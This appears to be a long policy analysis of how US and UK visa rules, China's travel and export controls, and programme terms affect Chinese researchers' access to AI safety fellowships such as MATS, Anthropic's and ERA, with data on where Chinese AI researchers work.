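Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, handles applications for Anthropic's fellowship and provides its Berkeley workspace, but runs its own five-month Astra Fellowship on different terms. Astra pays $8,400 a month and offers visa support to international applicants, according to the listing *Astra Fellowship*. The difference suggests that Anthropic's rule is at least partly a choice about how to run the programme. However, sponsoring a fellow may be harder for a company than for a research centre, and Anthropic has not explained its reasons.

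MATS accepts all nationalities, provides J-1 visas for foreign fellows in Berkeley and covers the cost, but US law can still keep Chinese researchers out. A consular officer can refuse the visa, and Proclamation 10043 bars some Chinese graduates altogether. Repealing the proclamation would help a graduate of Beihang University join MATS in Berkeley, but it would not make them eligible for Anthropic's fellowship.

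Some applicants also can't join because the time between the offer and the start date is too short to get a visa. MATS planned to send its offers for January 2027 in early to mid-November, which leaves nine to eleven weeks for the visa paperwork, the interview and any security check. OpenAI promised decisions by 25 July for a start on 14 September, just over seven weeks later. ERA holds its last interviews in early October for a start in mid-January, so its fellows have about three months, and they don't need a US visa.

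### The London office and UK visas

MATS tells applicants who have trouble getting a US visa that they can probably take part from its London office. It provides no visa support there, so this mainly helps people who already have the right to work in Britain or can get it themselves. Chinese citizens need a visa even for a short visit.

A visitor visa would be risky because visitors generally may not work in Britain, and a border officer could regard 12 weeks of full-time research on a stipend as work. MATS describes its stipend as a private grant for independent research, which might help the fellow's case but would not guarantee entry.

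Britain also has a visa for short exchanges and research fellowships, called Government Authorised Exchange, which allows research stays of up to two years. A fellow needs a sponsor to apply. Under the Home Office's *Workers and Temporary Workers* (2025), individual organisations normally cannot sponsor people on this visa, even if they can sponsor other workers. The sponsor is usually a body that runs an approved scheme, though universities and organisations endorsed by UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, can also sponsor researchers. People already in Britain on another visa generally have to leave and apply from abroad.

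For many Chinese applicants, the High Potential Individual visa is a better option. It lets recent graduates of leading foreign universities work in Britain without a sponsor or a job offer. Home Office's *High Potential Individual case-worker guidance* (2025) sets these main conditions:

- a degree from a listed university outside the UK, awarded within the past five years
- intermediate English
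- savings of at least £1,270, held for 28 days

The visa lasts two years, or three for someone with a doctorate, and nobody can have it twice. The list contains universities in the top 100 of at least two of three world rankings, except any the Home Secretary excludes. Each year has its own list, and the university must be on the list for the year of the degree.

According to the British Council, the 2023 university list for the UK's High Potential Individual (HPI) visa included Tsinghua, Peking, Zhejiang, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The government expanded the lists in November 2025. Chambers' *New expansion of the High Potential Individual (HPI) visa* reports that the new list has 80 universities, 33 of them American, and includes more Chinese universities than before.

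This visa also meets Anthropic's requirement, because the holder can work full-time in the UK. A recent Tsinghua graduate could get the visa and join the Anthropic fellowship in London without dealing with a US consulate. The same graduate could also use the MATS office in London.

The government granted 2,145 of these visas in the latest year for which Chambers had figures, well below the new limit of 8,000 applications a year. Chinese citizens made up 12% of holders, according to Irwin Mitchell's *UK Immigration White Paper*. If the same share applied that year, about 260 visas went to Chinese citizens across all fields, including those who had studied in the United States.

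Chinese graduates of British universities can also work without a sponsor on the Graduate visa. From January 2027 it will last 18 months for people without a doctorate, long enough for MATS and a 12-month extension.

### When UK technology clearance applies

Some foreign researchers in Britain also need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The government uses the scheme to keep knowledge that could support advanced weapons out of foreign military programmes. *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China.

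The scheme covers research degrees in computer science and artificial intelligence, but not taught master's courses in those subjects. A Chinese citizen starting a doctorate on interpretability at a British university would therefore need a certificate. A sponsored worker needs one only if all of these are true:

- the sponsor is also licensed to sponsor foreign students, as universities are
- the job belongs to one of the listed occupations, which include general researchers but not programmers
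- the work involves research at doctoral level or above in a listed subject

Most safety organisations are not universities, so their fellows will usually not need a certificate. Policy research is even less likely to require one because politics and law are not on the subject list. But a technical fellow at ERA might need a certificate if a university sponsored their visa.

Official guidance is less clear for someone on a High Potential Individual visa. *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* (2025), from the British foreign ministry (FCDO), applies the scheme to these visa holders only when they study, while the Home Office applies it to "study or research". The difference should not matter in MATS's own office, but a fellow who works in a mentor's university laboratory should ask that university whether the scheme applies before starting.

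The certificate is free, but it fits poorly with a short fellowship. Applicants must describe an agreed research project and get a new certificate if its content changes. ERA develops projects with its fellows after making offers, and GovAI gives fellows two weeks to explore the field before settling on a proposal. Before FCDO revised its guidance in January 2025, it also warned that applications took at least 30 working days, more than half the length of ERA's programme.

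### Three applicants

The table applies these rules to three Chinese citizens skilled enough to get an offer. The first is a doctoral student at a Beijing university that Proclamation 10043 does not cover. The second lives in China and has a degree from Beihang, which the proclamation probably covers. The third is about to finish a computer science doctorate in California.

| Programme | Doctoral student in Beijing | Beihang graduate in China | Finishing a US doctorate |
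|---|---|---|---|
| MATS in Berkeley | Possible with a J-1 visa | Almost certainly closed | Open with student work permission |
| MATS in London | Needs a UK visa without help from MATS | Needs a UK visa without help from MATS | Open with a High Potential Individual visa, if the university is listed |
| Anthropic Fellows | Closed without independent work permission | Closed without independent work permission | Open with OPT |
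| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Depends on unpublished conditions | Berkeley almost certainly closed; remote unclear | Depends on unpublished conditions |
| ERA and GovAI | Open with a sponsored UK visa | Open with a sponsored UK visa | Open, but returning to the US may be difficult |
| AISI technical jobs | Possible, but vetting is a problem | Possible, but vetting is a problem | Possible, but vetting is a problem |

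**The student in Beijing** can apply to MATS in Berkeley, but would have to take a break from the doctorate. MATS sometimes lets people with other duties work 20 hours a week, but not on a J-1 visa. After 12 weeks in Berkeley, the student could apply to do the extension of six to twelve months from Beijing, if the mentor agreed. The training could then continue despite visa limits on the first stage, but without daily contact with other researchers.

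An earlier degree could help the student get a High Potential Individual visa, which would open MATS in London and the Anthropic fellowship. A bachelor's degree finished at Peking University in mid-2023, for example, would count towards the visa until mid-2028. A doctoral classmate whose first degree came from a university not on the visa's list would not have this option. The most straightforward choices would then be ERA and GovAI, because they handle the visa process for participants.

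A student who held a full government scholarship in the previous 12 months needs written consent from the scholarship agency to get a High Potential Individual or Government Authorised Exchange visa. This could affect someone whose Chinese government award covered both fees and living costs.

**The Beihang graduate** has fewer choices. Proclamation 10043 prevents the graduate from attending MATS in Berkeley unless an exemption applies. Beihang is not among the universities that the British Council named on the 2023 list for the High Potential Individual visa. ERA and GovAI remain open in principle, although British officials may also look closely at a degree from a university with military links, especially if the graduate needs ATAS clearance.

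A later degree elsewhere can help in Britain, but not in the United States. Suppose the graduate had taken a master's degree at the University of Amsterdam in 2025. The graduate could spend two years in London and join Anthropic's fellowship there, because the British visa depends on the university that awarded the recent degree, and Amsterdam is listed. But the graduate could not get a J-1 visa for MATS in Berkeley, because Proclamation 10043 would still apply due to the earlier degree from Beihang.

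**The doctoral student in California** is the best placed of the three. A summer at MATS can count as part of the degree if the university agrees, and Anthropic's four-month programme fits easily into the 12 months of ordinary OPT after graduation. The STEM extension is less suitable because a stipend may not meet its conditions. The proposed $70,000 OPT fee could make the OPT route harder.

Britain is also a good fallback for this student, because a doctorate from a listed American university allows its holder to work in Britain for three years. But someone who leaves California for ten weeks in Cambridge may need a new US visa to return, so a Chinese citizen already in the US has good reason to choose a US programme.

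### Remote places

Remote work is the only option that avoids visas completely, but none of the programmes guarantees it. MATS decides case by case, based mostly on the mentor's wishes, and ERA expects most fellows to come to Cambridge. GovAI's fellowship takes place in person, with occasional exceptions for senior candidates. Anthropic allows remote fellows only in the US, Britain and Canada.

OpenAI's fellows may work remotely, but the company has not said publicly whether this includes China. Even if it does, fellows there would find the API credits OpenAI provides hard to use, because the company does not offer its API in mainland China. Fellows also have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so one in Beijing would have to rely mainly on open-weight models and other computing resources.

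Mentoring is also harder at a distance. MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. In winter, Beijing is 16 hours ahead of Berkeley. A weekly call is manageable, since 5 p.m. in Berkeley is 9 a.m. the next day in Beijing, but getting help is less convenient when an experiment fails at 3 p.m. in Beijing, which is 11 p.m. in Berkeley.

### Language, contacts and vetting

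All six organisations recruit in English. A MATS application usually involves two answers of about 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants may not use language models for any of the writing unless a particular test allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who do. MATS understandably wants applicants' own thinking, but the rule probably slows down applicants who normally use a model to correct their English. GovAI looks for clear and concise writing, which matters more in policy research than in a coding test. No programme reports how applicants' first language affects their chances.

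Personal contacts also affect who applies. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, ERA asked readers to encourage suitable people to apply, because even people who already know about the programme are more likely to apply if someone recommends it. ERA posted the call on the forum of the effective altruism movement, a mainly Western network that has funded and promoted much early AI safety work, and MATS advertises there too. A student at a university in Wuhan with no friends in that network may never hear of either programme, and would not be included in any count of rejected applicants.

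MATS, ERA, Anthropic and OpenAI all use references, which may add to this disadvantage. A letter from a well-known safety researcher could help an applicant more than one from a professor in China whom the selectors do not know. However, MATS sends referees its own questions instead of asking for a letter, and it gives applicants for technical research standard tests before mentors choose whom to accept. Both steps should help people without famous supervisors.

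The employers of some MATS mentors may also restrict what their staff can share with someone in China, or require approval for the collaboration. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, AISI and RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of defence work. Neither MATS nor these employers appear to publish rules on this, so an applicant may not learn of a problem until a mentor declines.

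AISI's vetting may exclude people who meet its nationality rule. AISI requires basic identity and criminal record checks, and strongly prefers technical applicants to be eligible for a counter-terrorism check. That check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A Chinese citizen with a British doctorate would normally meet the two-year condition, but a Chinese or American applicant who has not recently lived in Britain would not.

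Some policy programmes look for applicants who know about China. GovAI lists China studies among its relevant fields, and MATS encouraged people with a background in US-China relations to apply for autumn 2026. A Chinese researcher who reads official documents and technical reports in Chinese has an advantage in this work, although people from other countries can have this expertise too.

### How many Chinese researchers take part

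None of the six organisations appears to publish how many of its applicants or participants are Chinese citizens, or how many people lost a place because of a visa. MATS comes closest. It trained 446 fellows in its first four years and describes roughly half of its fellows as international, but that group could include people of other nationalities and Chinese students already in the US, as well as researchers who travelled from China.

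It is impossible to calculate how many Chinese researchers the visa rules keep out of safety programmes. Competition alone could keep the number of fellows from China low. ERA invites only about the top 20% of candidates to a first interview and planned to accept 30 to 35 fellows for January 2027, according to its *About the Fellowship* and its answers to applicants.

Even with good annual figures, it would take several years to detect the effect of a visa rule. MATS has averaged about 110 fellows a year. Suppose ten of them were Chinese citizens and a new rule cut the expected number to five. Small counts typically vary by chance by about the square root of the expected number, so the chance variation in the difference between one year before the rule and one year after would be about √(10 + 5), or 3.9 people. A fall of five is only 1.3 times that, so it could easily be due to chance. It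 would take about three years of data on each side before the expected fall was more than twice the chance variation.

Records of individual cases would be more useful. MATS arranges J-1 visas, so it should know how many fellows accepted an offer but could not come. If it published that number by nationality, and how many of them moved to London or worked remotely instead, outsiders could estimate the direct effect of visa refusals. The figure would still leave out people who never applied.

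Counting Chinese names in lists of fellows would not be a good substitute, because the count would include Americans, Singaporeans and other people of Chinese descent whom the rules on Chinese citizens do not affect.

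## China's own limits on travel and cross-border training

Records of visa refusals omit Chinese researchers who could not leave China. Since 2025 Chinese authorities have reportedly told some AI founders, executives and researchers to avoid certain trips or to ask permission first. In 2026 the government also tightened its published rules on taking technology abroad, and some of these rules apply to people who travel, teach or work with foreigners.

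### From travel advice to exit approval

In early 2025 Chinese authorities advised senior AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources. According to The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel*, authorities in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province told AI and robotics executives to visit the US or its allies only in urgent cases, though there was no formal ban. One start-up founder cancelled a US trip after receiving instructions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris, though he may have had other reasons.

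The advice covered US allies, so a place in London would not have solved the problem for someone who followed it.

In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could not travel abroad freely. This report also relied on unnamed sources. It is unclear how many employees were affected or whether the practice continues.

An employer can prevent an employee from travelling abroad by keeping their passport, although this is not legally an exit ban. *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (Song and Guan, 2026) explains that, for public officials, an organisation's own approval and passport procedures are internal matters, while border officers enforce only restrictions that a competent authority has formally imposed.

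On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was restricting foreign travel by AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The restrictions covered founders, researchers and executives, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* adds that the requirement to get permission applied to people on strategically important projects. In late September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Its sources expected the list of people covered to grow, according to InternetUA's summary of the report.

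All of this comes from unnamed sources. Three news organisations described similar restrictions over 18 months, which makes the general picture credible, but many later articles only repeat Bloomberg. The government has not published a list of the people covered, the criteria or the number of refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether an ordinary engineer on Alibaba's safety team needs approval.

A leading DeepSeek researcher who won a place at MATS would probably need permission to travel, whether to Berkeley, London or Singapore. Participating remotely would avoid the trip, but DeepSeek could still object to what the researcher might tell a foreign mentor.

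### The September 2026 exit rules

The published law on leaving China is narrower than the reported approval system. Article 4 of State Council Order 841, in force since 15 September 2026, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving if that person has violated export-control or technology-export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security (translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026).

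The same article limits two other kinds of exit ban to between six months and three years, but it sets no time limit for this one. The authority must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. It may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might learn of a ban only at the airport.

Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that the order does not create a new general approval system and that authorities are not allowed to stop someone solely because of their job or employer. China's immigration authority also said the order would not restrict normal activities, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). Global Times is a state newspaper, and the authority's statement is an official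 assurance that does not show how officers apply the order.

The exit approval that Bloomberg described must therefore have another basis. An older law lets central authorities stop citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests. Officials may be using that power, or they may just be pressuring employers.

Order 841 could still make companies more careful about safety researchers' trips. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether conversations, cloud storage, remote access or portable devices could transfer controlled technology abroad. They list AI research staff among the people who need particular attention and recommend a review before a former employee starts joint research overseas. A company that follows this advice might want to read a researcher's conference talk before approving the trip.

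### When training abroad counts as a technology transfer

China's new rules on outbound investment, State Council Order 837, took effect on 1 July 2026. They mention training explicitly, so they may look like a barrier to safety fellowships. Article 13, in the translation in Xinhua's *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, forbids investors to transfer technology that China prohibits from export by any of these means:

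- sending technical staff abroad
- organising people to work abroad
- giving technical guidance across borders
- arranging cross-border training

The investor needs permission for technology that China restricts but does not ban. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says some Chinese investors might previously have seen such activities as a legal grey area.

However, Article 13 applies only "when conducting outbound investment activities". Article 2 defines these as activities through which an investor in China acquires ownership, control, management rights or similar interests in foreign businesses or assets. A student who accepts a stipend from MATS acquires no such interest, and the knowledge in the training passes mostly from the mentor to the student. Two professors who write a paper together are not making an investment either.

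The article could apply to a Chinese AI company that opens a laboratory in Singapore and sends its safety team there to train local staff, but only if the team passes on technology that China prohibits or restricts. General lessons on interpretability would be allowed, but the company might need permission to teach an unpublished method on the restricted list.

### The draft controls on 23 AI technologies

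A government catalogue lists the technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. Until the final version takes effect, exporters have to register before sending any of the proposed technologies abroad.

The draft would prohibit the export of some technologies and require a licence for others. A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that the prohibited technologies include those for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and that those requiring a licence include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The draft would also prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

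The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export. It proposed these exemptions and easier procedures:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Using technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Giving foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls on model technology |
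| Releasing restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Joint research that uses foreign resources | Automatic licence |
| Taking part in international standards work | Automatic licence |
| Installing a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence needed, automatic in some lower-risk cases |

An automatic licence still requires an application, but the ministry said exporters could in effect go ahead as soon as they filed it. The interim registration also seems manageable for large companies. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, cleared it within days, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV (quoted in Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, described the controls as "not the end of open weight" in a headline in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.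 Researchers in other countries can probably continue to study Qwen and DeepSeek models.

The draft would cover a fellowship only if the fellow brought restricted technology to it. A student who experiments on a published model with published methods would not need a license, but an engineer who uses an employer's unpublished methods in the project might need one.

A joint paper is also safe in most cases, but China's exemption for published work is narrower than the American one. The US rules exclude research that its authors intend to publish, including drafts they exchange, while China's draft rules exempt technology already in the public domain. Co-authors who exchange an unpublished method on the restricted list might therefore need the automatic licence for joint research.

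Evaluation methods are the hardest case, especially for cybersecurity. A set of questions that tests whether a model lies does not resemble any of the technologies the ministry gave as examples. But Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory also tested models for hacking, which can involve software that guides a model through an attack. The laboratory might need a licence to share this software with a foreign partner if it finds vulnerabilities, and the draft could prohibit sharing it if it generates malicious code. The laboratory could publish a harmless test before sharing it, but publishing a working attack tool would defeat the purpose of safety research.

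The final catalogue could differ from the draft. What it covers will depend heavily on the technical descriptions, because "vulnerability discovery" could mean a company's secret system or a fairly ordinary test.

### Who is free to travel

The evidence suggests that students can leave much more easily than senior company staff, but "academics" are too varied to put in one group.

| Group | Limits on leaving | Evidence |
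|---|---|---|
| Founders and executives of important AI and chip companies | Exit approval, in some cases for close relatives too | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Leading researchers at private AI companies | Exit approval for those on strategic projects | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Key university researchers in sensitive fields | Older limits that vary by position | News reports without details |
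| Most students and other academics | No general approval requirement reported | Official assurances and a lack of reports to the contrary |

The third row comes partly from a Taiwanese news report, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). According to the report, China limited foreign travel by key university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned firms before it extended the limits to private companies. The report does not specify which AI researchers count as "key".

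Some academics also face limits because of their administrative posts. China's Supervision Law treats managers at publicly funded universities and research institutes as public officials, who may need their institution's approval for private travel. Song and Guan say this depends on a person's position, not just the type of institution, so a dean could need permission when a doctoral student in the same department does not.

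There is little evidence about students. The reports of exit approval concern company staff and their families. When the immigration authority and other officials explained Order 841, they mentioned study as one of the ordinary reasons for travel. No independent survey appears to have checked whether AI students have had more trouble leaving China since September 2026.

Academics who face no exit limits can still have trouble travelling. China's science association, for example, stopped paying for travel to NeurIPS. It is less clear whether exit limits apply to staff at state-backed laboratories. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which employs some of China's most active safety researchers, does not appear to publish its travel rules.

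Chinese citizens who work abroad have to consider China's exit rules when they visit home. Order 841 applies to a Chinese employee of a Californian laboratory during a family visit to Shanghai, even if that person has a US green card. It could be used against the employee only if they had broken a Chinese rule, and no public case appears to involve a safety researcher. Still, someone who previously worked for a Chinese AI company may wonder whether the authorities would see the new job as a transfer of that company's technology.

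### Beijing's reasons and the American measures

Chinese officials give security and competition as their reasons. When the outbound investment rules came out, they told Xinhua that geopolitical risks were rising and international competition was getting fiercer. The commerce ministry said the draft AI controls would help prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. It also described the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

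The government has not publicly explained the reported exit approval requirement. The Wall Street Journal's sources said authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential details or move abroad for good, that American companies could obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions and licensing, and that the US might detain executives as leverage in negotiations.

Some of these fears concern US government action, while others concern American companies attracting Chinese staff and buying Chinese start-ups. Bloomberg reported that officials became more worried after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* says that in July 2026 regulators were discussing how to keep Western buyers from acquiring other leading start-ups. US visa restrictions do not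 explain the fear that too many Chinese staff will leave, because the restrictions make it harder for them to join American companies.

The link to US policy is stronger for controls on models. In early July, Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a hawkish Washington research institute, describes this as mirroring the US order on Anthropic's models. China also had its own reason to act. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities.

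According to RANE, officials discussed restricting both open-weight and closed models, and considered making leaks of proprietary AI technology a national security offence. The October draft was milder towards open models. It offered automatic licences for open-source releases and joint research, which Beijing would have had little reason to do if it had only wanted to retaliate.

The outbound investment rules let Beijing retaliate by banning foreign organisations from trading with China if their home countries restrict Chinese investment, The Jerusalem Post reported. This power is separate from the rule on training, and the rules do not mention visas or AI safety. Rivalry with the United States probably explains much of China's tightening, but there is no good evidence that the chip controls or visa rules caused the limits on travel.

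### Why exit limits complicate estimates of visa effects

Suppose 100 senior company researchers in China want to attend a programme in California. Chinese authorities refuse permission to 40, and US consulates refuse visas to 15 of the 60 who apply, so 45 attend. Blaming US visa refusals for all 55 absences would overstate the number of visa refusals almost fourfold.

The effect of the visa rules also depends on whether China's limits stay in place. With those limits in place, 15 more people could attend if consulates stopped refusing these applicants. If China dropped its limits first, all 100 could apply and consulates would refuse 25, so the same US policy would appear to have a larger effect.

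Real data are harder to interpret because the two countries tightened their rules at about the same time. Chinese authorities were advising against US travel by early 2025, shortly before the State Department announced its plan to revoke some Chinese students' visas. The reported exit approval followed in 2026, as DHS was trying to limit student stays. A fall in Chinese visitors between 2024 and 2026 could result from any of these changes.

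Comparing destinations could help separate the effects of US visa rules from those of China's exit approval, which applies to foreign travel in general. If Chinese researchers stopped going to California but kept going to Singapore, visa rules would be a more likely cause than exit approval. This comparison works less well for senior staff, because the 2025 advice specifically discouraged trips to the US and its allies.

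Students are a better group for measuring the effect of US visa rules, since few appear to need exit approval. But China's limits may still affect their plans. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious AI specialists may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. If more students leave before they become important enough to need approval, China's limits could increase applications to foreign universities and hide part of the effect of US visa rules.

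## What the data show about where Chinese AI researchers go

Most estimates of where Chinese AI researchers go are based on conference papers, because visa records do not show who works on AI. Analysts look up where each author earned their first degree and treat one from China as a sign of Chinese origin. By this measure, most Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States stay there. But a growing majority of all Chinese-origin researchers work in China, and many have never studied or worked anywhere else.

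### Counts of conference authors

MacroPolo (2019), a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, sorted researchers who had papers at NeurIPS 2018 by country of origin, graduate school and current employer. It turned this work into the Global AI Talent Tracker, with editions for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo closed in 2025.

Two teams have since applied MacroPolo's method to NeurIPS 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, in Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, covered more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors. Stan's (2026) *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* reports that they used career histories authors had entered on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, and processed them with AI tools and human checks. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

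The table compares the results. Ma and Yang used the larger sample. The 2019 figures come from MacroPolo, as reported by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* "Working" includes studying for a doctorate.

| Share of authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, larger sample | 2025, random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
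| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% | 32% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 37% | 57% | 69% | 68% |

The two 2025 samples differ by up to six points. Ma and Yang included only people with a full career history on OpenReview, and some groups may fill in their profiles more carefully than others. But in both samples, more authors work in China than in the US, and the figures for Chinese-origin authors working in China are nearly the same.

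NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the number of authors in the US could grow even as their share fell. The falling share therefore does not mean that researchers left the country. Many of the additional authors were people in China who had not published at NeurIPS before.

NeurIPS is also an imperfect sample of the field. The Economist points out that scientists at Chinese universities often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive company laboratories. The sample may therefore undercount people at US frontier companies, including the Chinese researchers there. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, although the 483 included designers and marketing staff. According to a leaked list, half of the first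 researchers in Meta's "superintelligence lab" were from China.

### The ratio of 30 to 1

In October 2026 The New York Times reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. The Straits Times also ran the article, as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Other outlets repeated the ratio more loosely. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes the one researcher as making "the reverse move from the United States to China", which could easily mean a Chinese scientist going home.

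The ratio comes from Ma and Yang, and it compares two groups of NeurIPS 2025 authors:

- people with a first degree from China who work in the United States
- people with a first degree from the United States who work in China

It counts researchers by where they were in 2025, regardless of when they moved. It also leaves out nearly all Chinese scientists who returned home. Someone who studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Stanford and went back to Beijing is in neither group, because their first degree and their job are both in China. A Chinese citizen who earned a bachelor's degree in Michigan and then went home is in the second group, as an American-origin researcher in China.

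The imbalance seems to have narrowed since 2022, when there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the US for every American-origin researcher in China, but the second group is tiny. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a Paulson Institute figure that 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Ma and Yang found a rise of four points by 2025, which suggests about 42%, or some 1,500 people in their sample. A ratio of 30 to 1 implies only about 50 American-origin researchers in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller. If it had contained 1,000 authors, only about four would have been American-origin researchers in China, and two more would have lowered the ratio to roughly 30 to 1.

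Ma and Yang also report that the US had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures are close to the number of authors working in each country minus the number who earned their first degree there. They therefore seem to reflect moves over whole careers up to 2025, rather than moves during that year.

### Researchers who reached the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors to see how many would leave. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. An average of about 2% left US institutions each year.

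Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded start-ups, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot; two took senior posts at large technology companies; and five became professors at leading universities.

With a sample of 100, the true stay rate for this group could plausibly be between about 79% and 92%. All 100 had published at a top conference by 2019, so many were probably further along in their careers and more secure in their immigration status than a student who arrived in 2024.

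Larger surveys of doctoral graduates also show that most Chinese graduates stay in the United States. Burke cites official US data showing that 90% of Chinese science and engineering doctorates from 2006–08 were still in the country ten years later. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* reports that 83% of Chinese graduates from 2017–19 were there in 2023. CSET found a five-year stay rate of 91% among Chinese doctoral graduates in AI, but its research predates most of the current restrictions.

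Other evidence suggests that more Chinese researchers are returning to China. The Economist found that in 2019, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned, compared with 28% in 2025. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes Chinese researchers in all fields leaving the US "in their thousands".

These findings are compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's 87%. The Economist's figure covers people with graduate degrees from any foreign country, including recent graduates who were not in the 2019 sample, and 72% of the people it covers are still abroad. As for the thousands who left, the Quincy Institute puts the number of Chinese-origin graduates working in the US at more than 750,000, so even 5,000 departures a year would be less than 1% of them. Academics are a small part of that total, though, and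 could be leaving at a much higher rate.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek's researchers show how much a Chinese company can achieve with people trained in China. In April 2025, Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* traced the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five major papers. Only 24% had any US ties, and 63% of those had spent just one year there.

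An update published in June 2026 through the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, covers seven papers and 356 authors. It gives affiliations for 271 of them. Of these, 145, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, slightly down from 55.2% a year earlier. Depending on where the other 85 worked and studied, the share among all 356 authors could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

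The 80 authors with US experience had the most citations, 4,108 on average. Most of them now work in China, as do 70.3% of all the authors who had moved between countries. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the US had returned, and people with longer stays were no more likely to remain.

These return rates are weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because Johnston and Zegart studied only people who had written papers for DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, and almost all of them had some reason to be in China. A similar study of Google's Chinese-born authors would find that nearly all had stayed abroad. The count of home-trained authors is more informative, since DeepSeek did not hire mainly returnees, though it could have.

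Even so, DeepSeek may be less home-grown than is often claimed. Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. These findings could both be true, because the two groups may not be the same, and because a year as a visiting student at an American university counts as an affiliation but does not lead to a degree.

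### How a high stay rate can hide a falling inflow

A stay rate covers only people who arrived. It can remain high while fewer and fewer people come, as in this invented example:

| | Earlier group | Later group |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI graduates of Chinese universities | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Start a doctorate in the US | 500 | 300 |
| Remain in the US afterwards | 450 | 270 |
| Stay rate | 90% | 90% |
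| Share of all graduates who end up in the US | 45% | 13.5% |

The US gained 40% fewer researchers from the later group than from the earlier one, even though the stay rate was about the same. The number who did not go to the US rose from 500 to 1,700.

The total number of Chinese researchers in the US would also keep rising for years. Suppose 5,000 already live there and 2% leave each year. The total would grow by 350 a year if 450 new arrivals stayed annually, and by 170 if only 270 did.

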